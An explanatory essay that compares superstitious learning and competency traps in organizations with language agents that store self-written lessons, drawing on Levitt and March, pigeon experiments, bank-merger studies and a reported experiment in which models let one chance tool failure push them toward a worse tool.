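# Superstitious Learning and Competency Traps in Organizations and in AI Agents That Learn from Their Own Reflections

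## How organizations and language agents turn experience into rules

Organizational learning is the study of how firms, public agencies and other organizations change what they do in response to experience. Much of the research concerns learning that goes wrong, such as when organizations draw confident conclusions from a few results, credit success to the wrong causes, or keep refining procedures they should drop. A language agent is a language model that acts in steps, through tools or an environment, to complete a task. Since 2023, researchers have built some language agents that learn in a way broadly similar to organizations. These agents write down what an attempt seems to have taught them and read the note before later attempts. They may therefore make the same errors that organizations do.

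*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports a test of tool choice on eleven models. An agent has to make a backup and can use either of two tools that cost the same. In the run log, one tool (Ellery) worked in 309 of its last 365 runs and the other (Aldous) in 196 of 365. The log also includes a note that failures are independent one-off events. The agent calls Ellery, which fails with a temporary error. Alibaba's model Qwen 3.8 Max then writes a lesson for future runs that when one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other immediately, in the same run. Before the next scheduled backup, a fresh session of the same model reads the log, the last result and the lesson, and names Aldous as the tool it will call first. It explains that Ellery has just failed and the stored guidance is to fall back on the alternative. With an irrelevant note in memory instead of the lesson, the model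 names Ellery.

The failure did not justify switching tools. Counting it lowers Ellery's success rate from 84.7% to 84.4%, compared with 53.7% for Aldous. Since someone has to redo every failed backup by hand, starting with Aldous roughly triples the expected rework. The model also applied the lesson too broadly, turning advice about rescuing a run in progress into a rule about which tool to start with. Nakayashiki scripted the first run and assigned its failure, the model only named a tool without calling it, and the example comes from the cases in which the lesson changed the choice, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

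### Routines, history and targets

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) is the most useful account of how organizations turn experience into rules. It reviews existing research and builds a framework on three observations about behaviour in organizations.

Organizational behaviour is based on routines, which are rules, procedures or shared beliefs that guide what people do and persist after the people who formed them leave. The term is deliberately broad and includes forms, strategies and technologies, as well as the beliefs and codes that support the formal rules. People at work mostly match a procedure to a situation and much less often calculate consequences. A clerk who collects three quotes for every large order is following a routine, whether or not doing so has ever saved the firm money.

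Routines are also based on interpretations of the past more than on forecasts, and they change a little at a time as results come in. Levitt and March describe two ways this happens. In trial and error, an organization becomes more likely to use a routine after it succeeds and less likely after it fails. In search, the organization draws on a pool of alternative routines and adopts a better one when it finds one, so what it discovers depends on how rich the pool is and how hard it searches.

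Finally, organizations judge results against a target, or aspiration level, which is the level of performance that separates success from failure for the learner. People in organizations distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either, so a sales office with a target of 100 may treat 101 as more like 140 than like 99. Targets also change over time. Researchers usually assume that they follow some moving average of past results, so the same result can count as a success one year and a failure the next.

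Together, these observations describe learning as encoding inferences from history into routines. People who were not there then receive what Levitt and March call "the lessons, but not the history". A recruit picks up the rule from training, from a manual or by copying colleagues, and need not know what events produced it. This saves a lot of effort, but it also leaves the recruit unable to tell a rule based on thirty years of practice from one written after a single incident.

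Organizational memory is selective at each stage. Recording costs money, so much experience leaves no record, and managers sometimes declare a decision an exception so that it will not set a precedent. To conserve its routines, an organization must pass them on to newcomers. Police forces do this successfully, even when the behaviour they teach differs from what drew recruits to the job, but the process can break down when too many newcomers arrive at once. People are more likely to retrieve routines that they have used often or recently, and those that belong to the unit handling the matter.

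### Three obstacles in the structure of experience

Levitt and March trace some failures of learning to habits of individual judgement, such as neglecting sample size and tending to credit events to somebody's intentions. They argue that learning would still be difficult without these habits, because ordinary life is a poor experimental design. They name three problems with experience: its scarcity, redundancy and complexity.

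Paucity means that there is too little experience for the complexity and instability of what the organization is trying to understand. Suppose that someone without access to the log tries each backup tool once. At the logged success rates, Ellery works and Aldous fails in 39% of such trials, both tools give the same result in 53%, and only Aldous works in 8%. A single comparison therefore identifies the better tool less than half the time, even though the tools' success rates differ by 31 percentage points. Rare dangers are even harder to learn about. An accident with a 1% chance each year will be absent from twenty years of records about 82% of the time. Organizations can borrow experience from one another, but they tend to overestimate how much independent evidence supports a borrowed routine, and some of what they hear repeats what they themselves said earlier.

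Redundancy means that experience repeats itself. An organization that succeeds with a routine uses it more and gradually stops running the experiments that would reveal a better one. A firm that has placed 100 orders with one supplier and two with another learns little by placing order 103 with the familiar supplier. The result can shift its estimate of that supplier by at most one percentage point, and it adds nothing about the other. Variety then has to come from other sources, and several that Levitt and March identify are accidental, including noisy measurements that indicate failure when performance has not changed, half-trained newcomers, and mistakes in carrying out a routine. Unreliable retrieval is another, and they warned in 1988 that automating the recall of routines would remove the chance experiments that forgetful people perform.

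Complexity means that many causes act together. Other organizations are learning at the same time, and each firm's actions affect the others' outcomes. The same routine can therefore produce different results at different times, and different routines can produce the same result. As a remedy, Levitt and March propose making large changes, one at a time, but managers commonly prefer many small adjustments. Frequent adjustment also worsens the paucity problem, since each change alters the situation before anyone has gathered enough results to understand it.

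They accept that organizations can learn, citing ample evidence that routines built on experience improve performance. They also point out that the alternatives to learning, such as calculated choice and bargaining, lead to mistakes too.

### The loop of a language agent

An agent like the one in the backup example acts, receives an outcome, writes a lesson, stores it, retrieves it later and acts again. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns has to reach the model as text in its prompt. An episode is one attempt at a task, including its actions, observations and outcome. A lesson is text that an agent writes from one or more episodes and stores for later use. A reflection is a lesson about what went wrong or right in a single episode.

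*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the cycle with three components. An actor attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt by comparing the answer with a known one, applying a hand-written heuristic or asking a language model. A self-reflection model then receives the score, often just a pass or fail, along with the record of the attempt and any earlier reflections. It may infer that one action led to the errors after it, and write down what the agent should have done at that step. The environment resets, and the actor tries the same task again with the reflection in its prompt. The agent's memory usually holds one to three reflections.

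On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, an agent with this design completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, reflections added 8 percentage points beyond the gain from showing the agent its latest attempt. The environment supplied only a pass or fail, so the model had to infer from its own reading of the run which action was to blame. In Reflexion, a mistaken reading is at least tested quickly, because the agent's next attempt is at the same task. The design remains in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plan after a zero reward and keeps at most three plans in memory.

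*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons from one task to another. Its agent first collects episodes on training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries after failures. A model then examines pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, and lists of successes from different tasks. It uses these to maintain a set of rules, and can add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. Each new rule starts with a count of two. Upvotes and edits raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the rule is removed at zero. *ExpeL* uses voting because even a successful attempt may contain poor steps that mislead the model drawing rules from it. Editing is a form of consolidation, the merging or rewriting of stored episodes and lessons into shorter, more general text.

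For a new task, the agent gets one try, with the complete list of rules and the most similar past successes in its prompt. On HotpotQA it succeeded in 39% of cases, against 28% for the same kind of agent without this learning. When Zhao and colleagues also fed the individual reflections into the rule-writing step, success fell to 29%. They suggest this happened because reflections sometimes contain invented claims. The rule-writing prompt includes the line "Do not mention the trials in the rules", so it requires the separation of lesson from history that Levitt and March observed in organizations, although the agent can still use whole successful episodes as examples. All the environments were deterministic, so a sound action could not fail through bad luck in the environment, and the situation of the backup tool could not arise.

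A later system, *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), works without a separate training stage or a supply of correct answers. Its agent receives tasks one after another. For each new task, it searches its memory for the most similar earlier tasks (by default, only one) and adds the titles and contents of the associated lessons to the prompt. After the agent acts, the same language model labels the episode a success or a failure without access to the right answer. On a set of online shopping tasks, these labels were correct 72.7% of the time.

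If an attempt is labelled a success, the model is instructed to analyse why it worked and extract strategies that transfer. If it is labelled a failure, the model is instructed to reflect on the causes and write lessons or ways to prevent a repeat. In both cases the model writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short content field. The system adds these items to the memory and never removes any. It also stores the original episode, but an agent that retrieves an item sees only its title and content.

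These lessons help on average. Across 684 web tasks, success with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.5% without memory to 48.8% with it. On the shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone gave 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised that to 49.7%. However, success dropped to 44.4% when Ouyang and colleagues retrieved four past experiences instead of one. In an extension, the agent attempts each task several times and compares the attempts before it writes any lessons. This directly addresses the paucity of experience, but few organizations could do the same.

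The lesson about the backup tools came from a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's failure instruction, which requires the model to first work out why the attempt failed. The routing has branches for success and failure, but none for a sound decision that turned out badly by chance.

### Corresponding parts

The two processes line up fairly well, part by part.

| Part of the process | In an organization | In a language agent |
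|---|---|---|
| Carrier of what was learned | Routine | Lesson |
| Raw material | Events, as members interpret them | One episode or a few, as text |
| Standard of success | Target, which shifts with past results | Success signal: a known answer, a heuristic or a model's verdict |
| Loss of first-hand memory | Staff turnover | A fresh session |
| Means of passing it on | Training, manuals, imitation | Text in the prompt |
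| What comes to hand | Routines in frequent or recent use, or close to the responsible unit | The latest reflections (Reflexion), all rules (ExpeL), lessons from the most similar task (ReasoningBank) |
| Source of untried actions | Newcomers, slips, noisy measurement | Randomness in the model's output |

Employee turnover is less like a fresh session than the table suggests. Employees leave a few at a time, and colleagues who remember stay behind, but a new session starts with only what is in the prompt.

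Levitt and March (1988) trace the problems of learning to human cognitive habits, features of organizations, and the structure of experience. Experiments would have to show whether language models share the human habits, and a single agent has no promotions or internal politics. But scarce, repetitive and complex experience would trouble any learner, so errors that follow from the structure of experience could also occur in agents. Two candidates from the 1988 account are superstitious learning and the competency trap. In superstitious learning, the lesson feels convincing, but the learner is wrong about how actions and outcomes are linked. In a competency trap, practice with an inferior procedure makes it work better now than a superior one that the learner has hardly tried.

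In the backup case, the model had abundant data. The results of 730 runs were in its prompt when it wrote the lesson and again when it chose the tool. It still based the lesson mainly on one failure, because the loop requires a lesson after each episode. The design of an agent's memory can thus create the paucity problem even when data is abundant.

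## Superstitious learning in organizations

By Levitt and March's definition, an organization learns superstitiously when it is wrong about cause and effect but convinced it is right. A firm that knows it is only guessing at a cause has not learned superstitiously, even if its guess is wrong.

One of their examples is promotion. Companies promote managers whose results were good, so executives have mostly seen their own decisions succeed and come to overestimate how much they control the risks their companies face. Suppose that 1,000 managers each take five gambles at even odds. About 31 of them will win all five by luck. If the company promotes those 31, its executives will have perfect records but no special skill, and their careers will give them no reason to suspect they were lucky.

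### Pigeons fed by a clock

The word "superstitious" in this sense goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each bird in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

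Skinner thought it obvious that a bird would do more often whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared, which would make it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appeared. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. After Skinner stopped the food, one bird that had taken to hopping from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped. Later, when the hopping had died out again and the food resumed, the bird took up walking around the cage instead.

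Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behaviour second by second. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds on one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds on another. The birds showed two kinds of behaviour. Interim activities, such as turning in circles and flapping, came soon after a feeding and rarely coincided with the next one, so food could hardly have rewarded them. The terminal response began later in the interval and usually continued until the food arrived.

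In all four birds, the terminal response became pecking at the wall that held the feeder. Skinner's explanation does not easily account for this. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and this behaviour also coincided with food most often. Accidental reward should have strengthened it, but it stopped abruptly, and pecking, which food prompts in pigeons anyway, replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag do accept that other habits can persist for long periods in experiments of this type.

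The organizational concept concerns what people come to believe about causes, so it does not depend on who is right about pigeons. But the 1971 experiment suggests that when rewards arrive regardless of behaviour, a learner may settle into a routine it was already inclined to adopt. A bank that expands after a good year may have wanted to expand all along, so a routine that follows a success was not necessarily learned from it.

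### When success barely depends on the action

Levitt and March trace much superstitious learning to situations in which an organization's judgement of its own success hardly depends on what it did. Almost any routine leads to success when times are very good or targets are very low, and none does when times are very bad or targets are very high. Leaders have the same effect when they interpret every result favourably or every result unfavourably.

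Suppose that a company's sales offices win 95% of the contracts they bid for, whatever routine they follow, and that one office adds a useless second sign-off to each bid. The office still has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of winning its next ten contracts, and its staff may well credit the sign-off. Ten wins are decent evidence that the office's procedure as a whole works, but they are no evidence that the sign-off helps, because they would have been just as likely without it.

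Now suppose the company has 100 offices and half happen to adopt the sign-off. After ten bids each, about 30 offices will have a perfect record with it and about 30 will have a perfect record without it. The two groups will have equally impressive evidence for opposite practices. Levitt and March expect this of an organization that always succeeds. It repeats whatever it did early on and neglects the alternatives, so fairly arbitrary first choices determine which routines it commits to.

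An organization that almost always fails has the opposite problem. If every routine succeeds only 5% of the time, and the organization drops a routine whenever it fails, it will change routines after about 19 of every 20 attempts. Even a routine that doubled the chance of success to 10% would survive its first use only one time in ten. The organization is mostly switching routines at random, though its members may feel that they are learning a great deal because each failure seems to rule something out.

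Targets that adjust to past results can also stop success from depending on what a firm does. Suppose a firm has two routines, A and B. Routine A produces 100 units a year on average and routine B produces 120. Each routine's annual output varies by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units. B is the better routine, but whether the firm can see this from its successes and failures depends on the target.

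| Target | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 80 units | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Fixed at 110 units | 16% | 84% |
| Fixed at 140 units | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| Last year's result, same routine | 50% | 50% |

A target of 110 separates the routines well, while targets of 80 and 140 barely separate them. A target equal to last year's result is the extreme case of fast adaptation. When the firm first switches from A to B, it has a 92% chance of beating the previous year. After that it is comparing B with B, so the chance falls to 50%. If B produces 130 units in a lucky year, the firm has only a 16% chance of beating that figure the next year, and it may respond to the "failure" by abandoning its better routine.

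Slow adaptation leaves a firm above or below its target for years at a time, much like the fixed targets of 80 and 140. The same can happen when each firm adopts the industry average as its target, since some firms will stay above average and others below. Levitt and March favour a target that tracks past performance "but not too closely", because it produces a fairly steady rate of failure at any level of performance, which keeps an organization searching. This does not ensure that the search will identify the right causes.

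The problem in this example comes from reducing each result to a success or a failure. If the firm kept the numbers instead, then after three years with each routine, B's average would be higher than A's 99% of the time, whatever the managers' target.

### Confidence and results in bank mergers

Arithmetic can show that superstitious learning is possible, but evidence from real organizations is harder to get. In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo (2005) tried to test for it statistically using mergers of US banks. Acquisitions suit such a test because they involve many decisions in a short time, and because the buyer usually absorbs the acquired bank, which makes its later performance hard to measure. Managers may therefore be unsure whether a past deal succeeded. Zollo calls this outcome ambiguity and distinguishes it from causal ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what causes what.

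He argues that managers who cannot measure their past results treat the number of deals they have done as a measure of their skill. Their confidence then grows faster than their competence, which he calls a confidence trap. He cites the American bank Banc One, which had long experience of moving acquired banks onto its own computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank already in the middle of another system change, it relied on its established routines and attempted both conversions at once. A long period of instability followed.

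The survey went to the 250 largest US bank holding companies in 1996, after interviews with 45 decision-makers at 12 banks. Seventy of the companies had made no acquisition since 1985, and 16 had themselves been acquired. Of the other 164 companies, 51 replied (31%, although the paper prints 31.7%). Zollo dropped four for incomplete answers and 18 for too few acquisitions, which left 29 banks and 167 acquisitions between 1986 and 1995.

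Respondents, mostly heads of corporate development or merger integration, rated each past acquisition on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Perceived past success was the share of a bank's earlier deals rated in the top two categories. Zollo measured actual performance as the buyer's stock return over the 36 months after the deal, compared with a portfolio of companies of similar size and market-to-book ratio. He measured experience by the number of earlier acquisitions, and codification by the number of tools the bank had developed for managing them, such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. Variety of experience was the average difference in quality between the banks the buyer had previously acquired.

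The managers' ratings had almost no relation to the stock returns, with a correlation of 0.063. Higher perceived success in earlier deals predicted worse performance in the next one. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived past success was associated with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower, after controlling for the size of both banks, the overlap of their markets, the quality of the target and the depth of integration.

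This relationship was stronger in more experienced banks. In Zollo's fullest model, the coefficient for perceived past success is −0.14 at average levels of experience, codification and variety. For a bank with one standard deviation more experience (roughly ten more acquisitions), it is −0.32. The negative relationship disappears with one standard deviation more codification (about four more tools), which brings the coefficient to +0.05, or one standard deviation more variety, which brings it to zero.

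These figures come from the 2005 working paper. The abstract of the published article, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), reports all four results in the same directions: the relationship is negative, it grows stronger with experience, and it weakens with codified knowledge and with more varied experience.

Zollo considers whether regression to the mean could explain the basic result, since an unusually good record is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. He uses the effect of experience to rule this out. A simpler reply is that regression to the mean can explain why a bank with an excellent record does worse than before, but not why it does worse than banks with poor records.

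Other problems are harder to dismiss. Respondents rated all the deals in 1996, when they already knew how the later ones had gone. If a recent merger had gone badly, the earlier ones may have looked better by comparison, and this alone could produce a negative relationship. The three-year windows also overlap when one bank makes several acquisitions, so the 167 observations are not fully independent. Finally, Zollo infers confidence from the ratings rather than measuring it.

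The result for codification is promising but has the same limits. Zollo attributes it to managers having to share their mistakes, set out their reasoning and expose hidden assumptions when they write a manual together. Banks that write manuals may also be better run. Either way, the finding comes from groups of managers reviewing many deals, so it may not apply to an agent that writes up each run on its own.

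### Managers who blame the workers

An action can also mislead people by working at first. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman describe such a case in *Superstitious Learning*, published in The Systems Thinker. A manager whose factory produces too little can make people work harder or give them time to fix the processes that cause defects. The choice depends on what the manager thinks is wrong. Defective products are easy to see on the factory floor, next to the person who made them, while the faulty process behind them may be far away and weeks in the past. The manager can therefore easily conclude that the workers are lazy or careless.

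The manager then applies pressure. Suppose workers had been spending 36 hours a week on production and 4 on improving the process. Under pressure they put all 40 hours into production, and output immediately rises by 11%. Suppose output per hour then falls by 1% a month because nobody is improving the process. After three months, output is still about 8% above its original level, and it takes about 11 months to fall below that level. A manager who reviews the change after one quarter will reasonably think that the workers had been holding back. When output eventually drops, a manager who believes this has a reason to apply more pressure.

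Repenning and Sterman add that workers caught between higher goals and tighter controls may secretly cut corners and manipulate the figures. This raises output briefly but creates more process problems. The manager's action therefore harms the factory and also distorts the evidence, so reviewing the reported numbers more carefully might not help.

Their evidence includes two improvement programmes in the electronics division of a large manufacturer. In the first, a new manufacturing manager with almost no budget toured the plants, picked parts out of bins and asked why they had been in inventory so long. Staff began experimenting with ways to speed up production. Over several years, the average time to make a product fell from more than 15 days to less than one, and the company cancelled two planned plants because it no longer needed the space.

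The second programme tried to improve product development. It had the support of top management and a dedicated team, which spent two years designing a detailed process for engineers to follow. The company estimated that the programme achieved 80% of its goal of moving to new design software but only 20% of its other objectives. Repenning and Sterman conclude that managers escaped superstitious learning in the first programme but became more deeply stuck in it during the second.

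This is a plausible reading, but the two programmes differed in much more than the managers' beliefs. A part sitting in a bin is easy to notice, whereas a delay in an engineering project may have no visible sign for months. Repenning and Sterman also built simulation models of the process, which can show that the vicious cycle is possible but not how many factories are in one.

### Related errors and a harmless ritual

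In superstitious learning, people form a false belief from experience. An engineer who gets a false belief about a machine by misreading its manual has not learned superstitiously, because the belief did not come from her experience with the machine.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It can occur without any false belief about causes. A board may reward a manager for winning a reckless bet even though every member knows that luck decided it. Conversely, the sales office with the useless sign-off may judge each bid fairly and still be wrong about why it wins.

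Overconfidence is too much certainty, and a firm can be overconfident even when its belief is correct. It may be right that fast delivery wins customers but overestimate how well it can deliver. Zollo's confidence trap is closer to overconfidence than to the 1988 definition of superstitious learning. His results are therefore better evidence that perceived success is associated with misplaced confidence than that the banks were wrong about particular causes.

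A harmless ritual is harder to classify. Imagine a sales team that takes a second to ring a bell before every pitch and wins 95% of its pitches. The definition of superstitious learning does not require any loss, so the ritual qualifies if the team believes that the bell helps win contracts, but not if they ring it because it is fun.

Zollo illustrates an intermediate possibility with the chipmaker Intel. Its managers are unsure what gives their factories such high yields, so they copy existing factories in every detail, down to the colour of the walls and the size of the screws. Much of this copying is probably useless. But the managers claim only that they cannot rule out that these details matter, so their belief is accurate even if the practice is wasteful. An observer who saw only the copying could not tell whether the managers actually believed that the colour of the walls affected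 yields.

Rituals that seem harmless often have hidden drawbacks. Inside Science, a science news service, notes that superstitious behaviour makes animals waste energy or miss opportunities. An organization can also miss the chance to understand itself. A team that credits its wins to ringing the bell may cut back on the preparation that wins contracts, and after a lost pitch it may spend its time discussing whether somebody rang the bell properly.

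### When there is too little data to do better

Calling all this superstition may be unfair, because organizations often have little evidence and have to act anyway. *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (Foster and Kokko, 2008) modelled when natural selection would favour treating two events as cause and effect, and concluded that superstitious or seemingly superstitious behaviour is an inevitable part of adaptation. *Superstitious Behavior as a Byproduct of Intelligent Adaptation* (Denrell, 2009) extends the argument to organizations.

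A small calculation supports the objection. Suppose that a safety check takes 10 minutes and a failed job wastes 20 hours. The organization thinks there is one chance in five that the check halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, and four chances in five that it does nothing. On average the check saves 12 minutes per job (a fifth of 5% of 1,200 minutes), which is more than the 10 minutes it takes, so it is worth doing even though it is probably useless. Testing it would also be difficult. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 430 jobs with the check and 430 without, and many organizations will never have that many comparable jobs.

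But this justifies only performing the check, not believing that it works, and the definition of superstitious learning concerns the belief. An organization could record in one sentence that it performs the check as a low-effort precaution, that the evidence for it is weak, and that someone should test it if the opportunity arises. If it records only that the check prevents failures, later readers will not know that there is anything to test.

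Some organizations also have more evidence than they use. If the company with 100 sales offices pooled its records, it would have 500 bids with the second sign-off and 500 without, enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the safety example. An office that looked only at its own ten bids would learn nothing about the sign-off.

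## Lessons that agents write from lucky, unlucky and misjudged outcomes

A language agent that writes a lesson after every run has even less evidence to learn from than a sales office with ten bids. It has one result, which may be due to chance, and in many designs the agent itself judges whether that result was a success. Psychologists studied how people handle a single result long before anyone built such agents.

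### Outcome bias in people

Outcome bias is hard to demonstrate because judging a decision by its result is often sensible. If a surgeon knows things that an observer does not, a patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon took too large a risk. Results can also reveal the odds. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns roughly how many are red, but would learn nothing about the odds from a deck they already knew was ordinary.

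In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ruled out both explanations by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and then how the decision turned out. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The man recovers in one version and dies in the other.

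Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. This difference probably understates the effect, since each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The participants whom Baron and Hershey asked agreed that results should not affect the ratings, although results had affected theirs.

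The original experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and reported the same conclusion in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

### 256 cases with assigned luck

The backup tools described earlier come from a similar test of language models. Nakayashiki generated 256 artificial cases, each with a routine job such as exporting data or sending invoices, two tools, and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

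For each case, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run with one of the tools and assigned it a success or a temporary error. Eleven models then wrote lessons from these runs, using ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous run's result and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run.

In some sessions, the memory item was the lesson from that run. In the comparison conditions, it was the lesson the model had written from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the job, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Some sessions used lessons that the models wrote under two altered instructions. Each model received 32 questions per case in total, and the models gave 90,084 usable answers.

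In one sample log, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240, so a single failure should matter little. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, and it would have to fail 95 times in a row to fall below the worse tool's 60.4%. Nakayashiki kept only cases in which the better tool would still lead by at least 10 percentage points if it failed once more and the other tool succeeded once more.

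After the better tool failed by chance, agents given the lesson from that failure named the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. Agents given either an irrelevant fact or a lesson from a success did so in 0.4% of runs. All of these agents had the same log and the same report of the failure, so the report alone hardly affected the choice.

The lesson alone did not affect the choice either. Sessions that read the same failure lesson after a reported success of the better tool named the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki's main measure is therefore how much more the choice depends on the previous result when sessions read the lesson (11.6% minus 0.1%) than when they read the irrelevant fact (0.4% minus 0.1%). The difference is 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6).

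Part of this effect could come from mentioning the failure twice, once in the report and once in the lesson. Ruling that out would have required giving some sessions a memory item that restated the failure without any advice, which Nakayashiki names as the most direct next control.

Switching tools does modest harm on average. At the success rates in the sample log, starting with the worse tool raises the chance of redoing the job by hand from 16% to 40%. If sessions switch to it 11.6% of the time, this adds about three jobs redone by hand per hundred runs that follow a failure. For Qwen 3.8 Max, which switched 39.1% of the time, it adds about nine.

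### When a failure might mean something

Some switches in the experiment may have been reasonable. Half of the logs included a note that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points with the note and 18.1 without it. About four-fifths of the average effect therefore came from cases without the note, where the tool might still have been down.

Suppose that a broken tool always fails and that the other tool is unaffected. With the success rates in the sample log, switching then makes sense only if there is at least a 28% chance that the better tool is still broken, because a 72% chance of an 84.2% success rate is about equal to the other tool's 60.4%. A 28% chance seems high, since the prompt described both tools as operational and the log as stable for months. In sessions with an irrelevant fact, the models were also shown the failure but almost never switched,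 which suggests that they did not usually treat it as a sign of a lasting fault.

Switching was an error when the log included the note, so the remaining 4.2 points are the better estimate of how much chance misled the models. Because the two halves of the experiment used different cases, the gap between them is only a rough measure of the note's effect.

Even a clear error of this kind is not necessarily superstitious learning, which requires a false belief about cause and effect. In the backup example, the model applied reasonable advice too broadly, which it could have done without a false belief about why the first tool had failed.

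A lesson by xAI's Grok 4.7 fits the definition of superstitious learning. The log listed 155 successes in 180 runs for one build tool and 119 in 180 for the other, along with the note about independent failures. After a single failure of the better tool, the model wrote that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check" and advised switching tools at the first infrastructure error. The next session started with the worse tool. In a stable system with independent failures, the historical success rate is the best available guide, so the model had formed a confident, false belief from one run. Nakayashiki did not count how many lessons contained such beliefs, so the experiment does not show how common superstitious learning was.

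### Lucky successes

Lessons from lucky successes had no comparable effect. When the scripted agent had used the worse tool and it happened to work, models in later sessions named that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. The estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an exception. It named the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact, but the difference did not pass the stricter of Nakayashiki's two statistical tests.

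ReasoningBank's failure instruction may explain the asymmetry, because asking why a run failed implies that something needs to change. After a lucky success, the agent has no such prompt to change, and the evidence in the log still supports the better tool. Another possible explanation is a difference in the scripts. The agent that chose the better tool cited that tool's reliability, while the agent that chose the worse one gave no reason. Nakayashiki did not test either explanation.

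This is almost the reverse of the pattern in organizations, where the main examples involve success, such as Levitt and March's promoted managers and the confident banks in Zollo's study. The reason may be that the managers had no log showing how the decisions they rejected would have turned out, whereas every session in the experiment had the full record of both tools. A lucky success might well mislead an agent without such a log.

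### Differences between models

The models vary widely around the average. This table shows the share of cases in which each model named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Standard lesson | Lesson with decision-quality note | Lesson from single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
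| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

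Each model read only its own lessons, so a low figure could result from writing better lessons or from reading them more critically. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the choice had been sound, that about one run in eight fails anyway, and that future runs should keep using the same tool. This lesson contained no bad advice for a later session to reject.

Searching the lessons for the name of the worse tool would not have identified the problem, because Opus named that tool in 67% of its failure lessons and never switched, while Grok named it in none of its failure lessons and switched in 10.5% of cases.

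Resistance to direct orders also poorly predicted whether a model would resist its own lessons. Kimi K3 ignored the bare order to use the worse tool in all 1,024 answers, and Grok followed it in only 4, but both switched to that tool after reading their own lessons. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting bad instructions would have missed this.

### Two changes to the writing instruction

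Nakayashiki tried two simple remedies. The first was a decision-quality note, three sentences added to ReasoningBank's instructions. In it, Nakayashiki asks the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, explains that one outcome does not settle this, and tells the model to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. With the note, the average rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

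The other remedy uses the same instruction for successes and failures, and allows "no change needed" as an output. With this remedy, the rate fell to 3.1%. Either of the two changes could explain the improvement, because they were made together.

The effects again varied a lot between models. Of the six models with a clear effect, the decision-quality note reduced harm in three and the single instruction in five, by Nakayashiki's criteria. Mistral Large 4 did not clearly benefit from either. The note's partial success is perhaps unsurprising, since Baron and Hershey's participants also let results influence them while believing that they should not.

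Both remedies might have a drawback that the experiment could not detect, because every failure was temporary and the right lesson was always to change nothing. If a tool had actually broken, an agent with permission to change nothing might have kept using it. A fair test would mix chance failures with real faults, and count both unnecessary changes and failures to make necessary ones.

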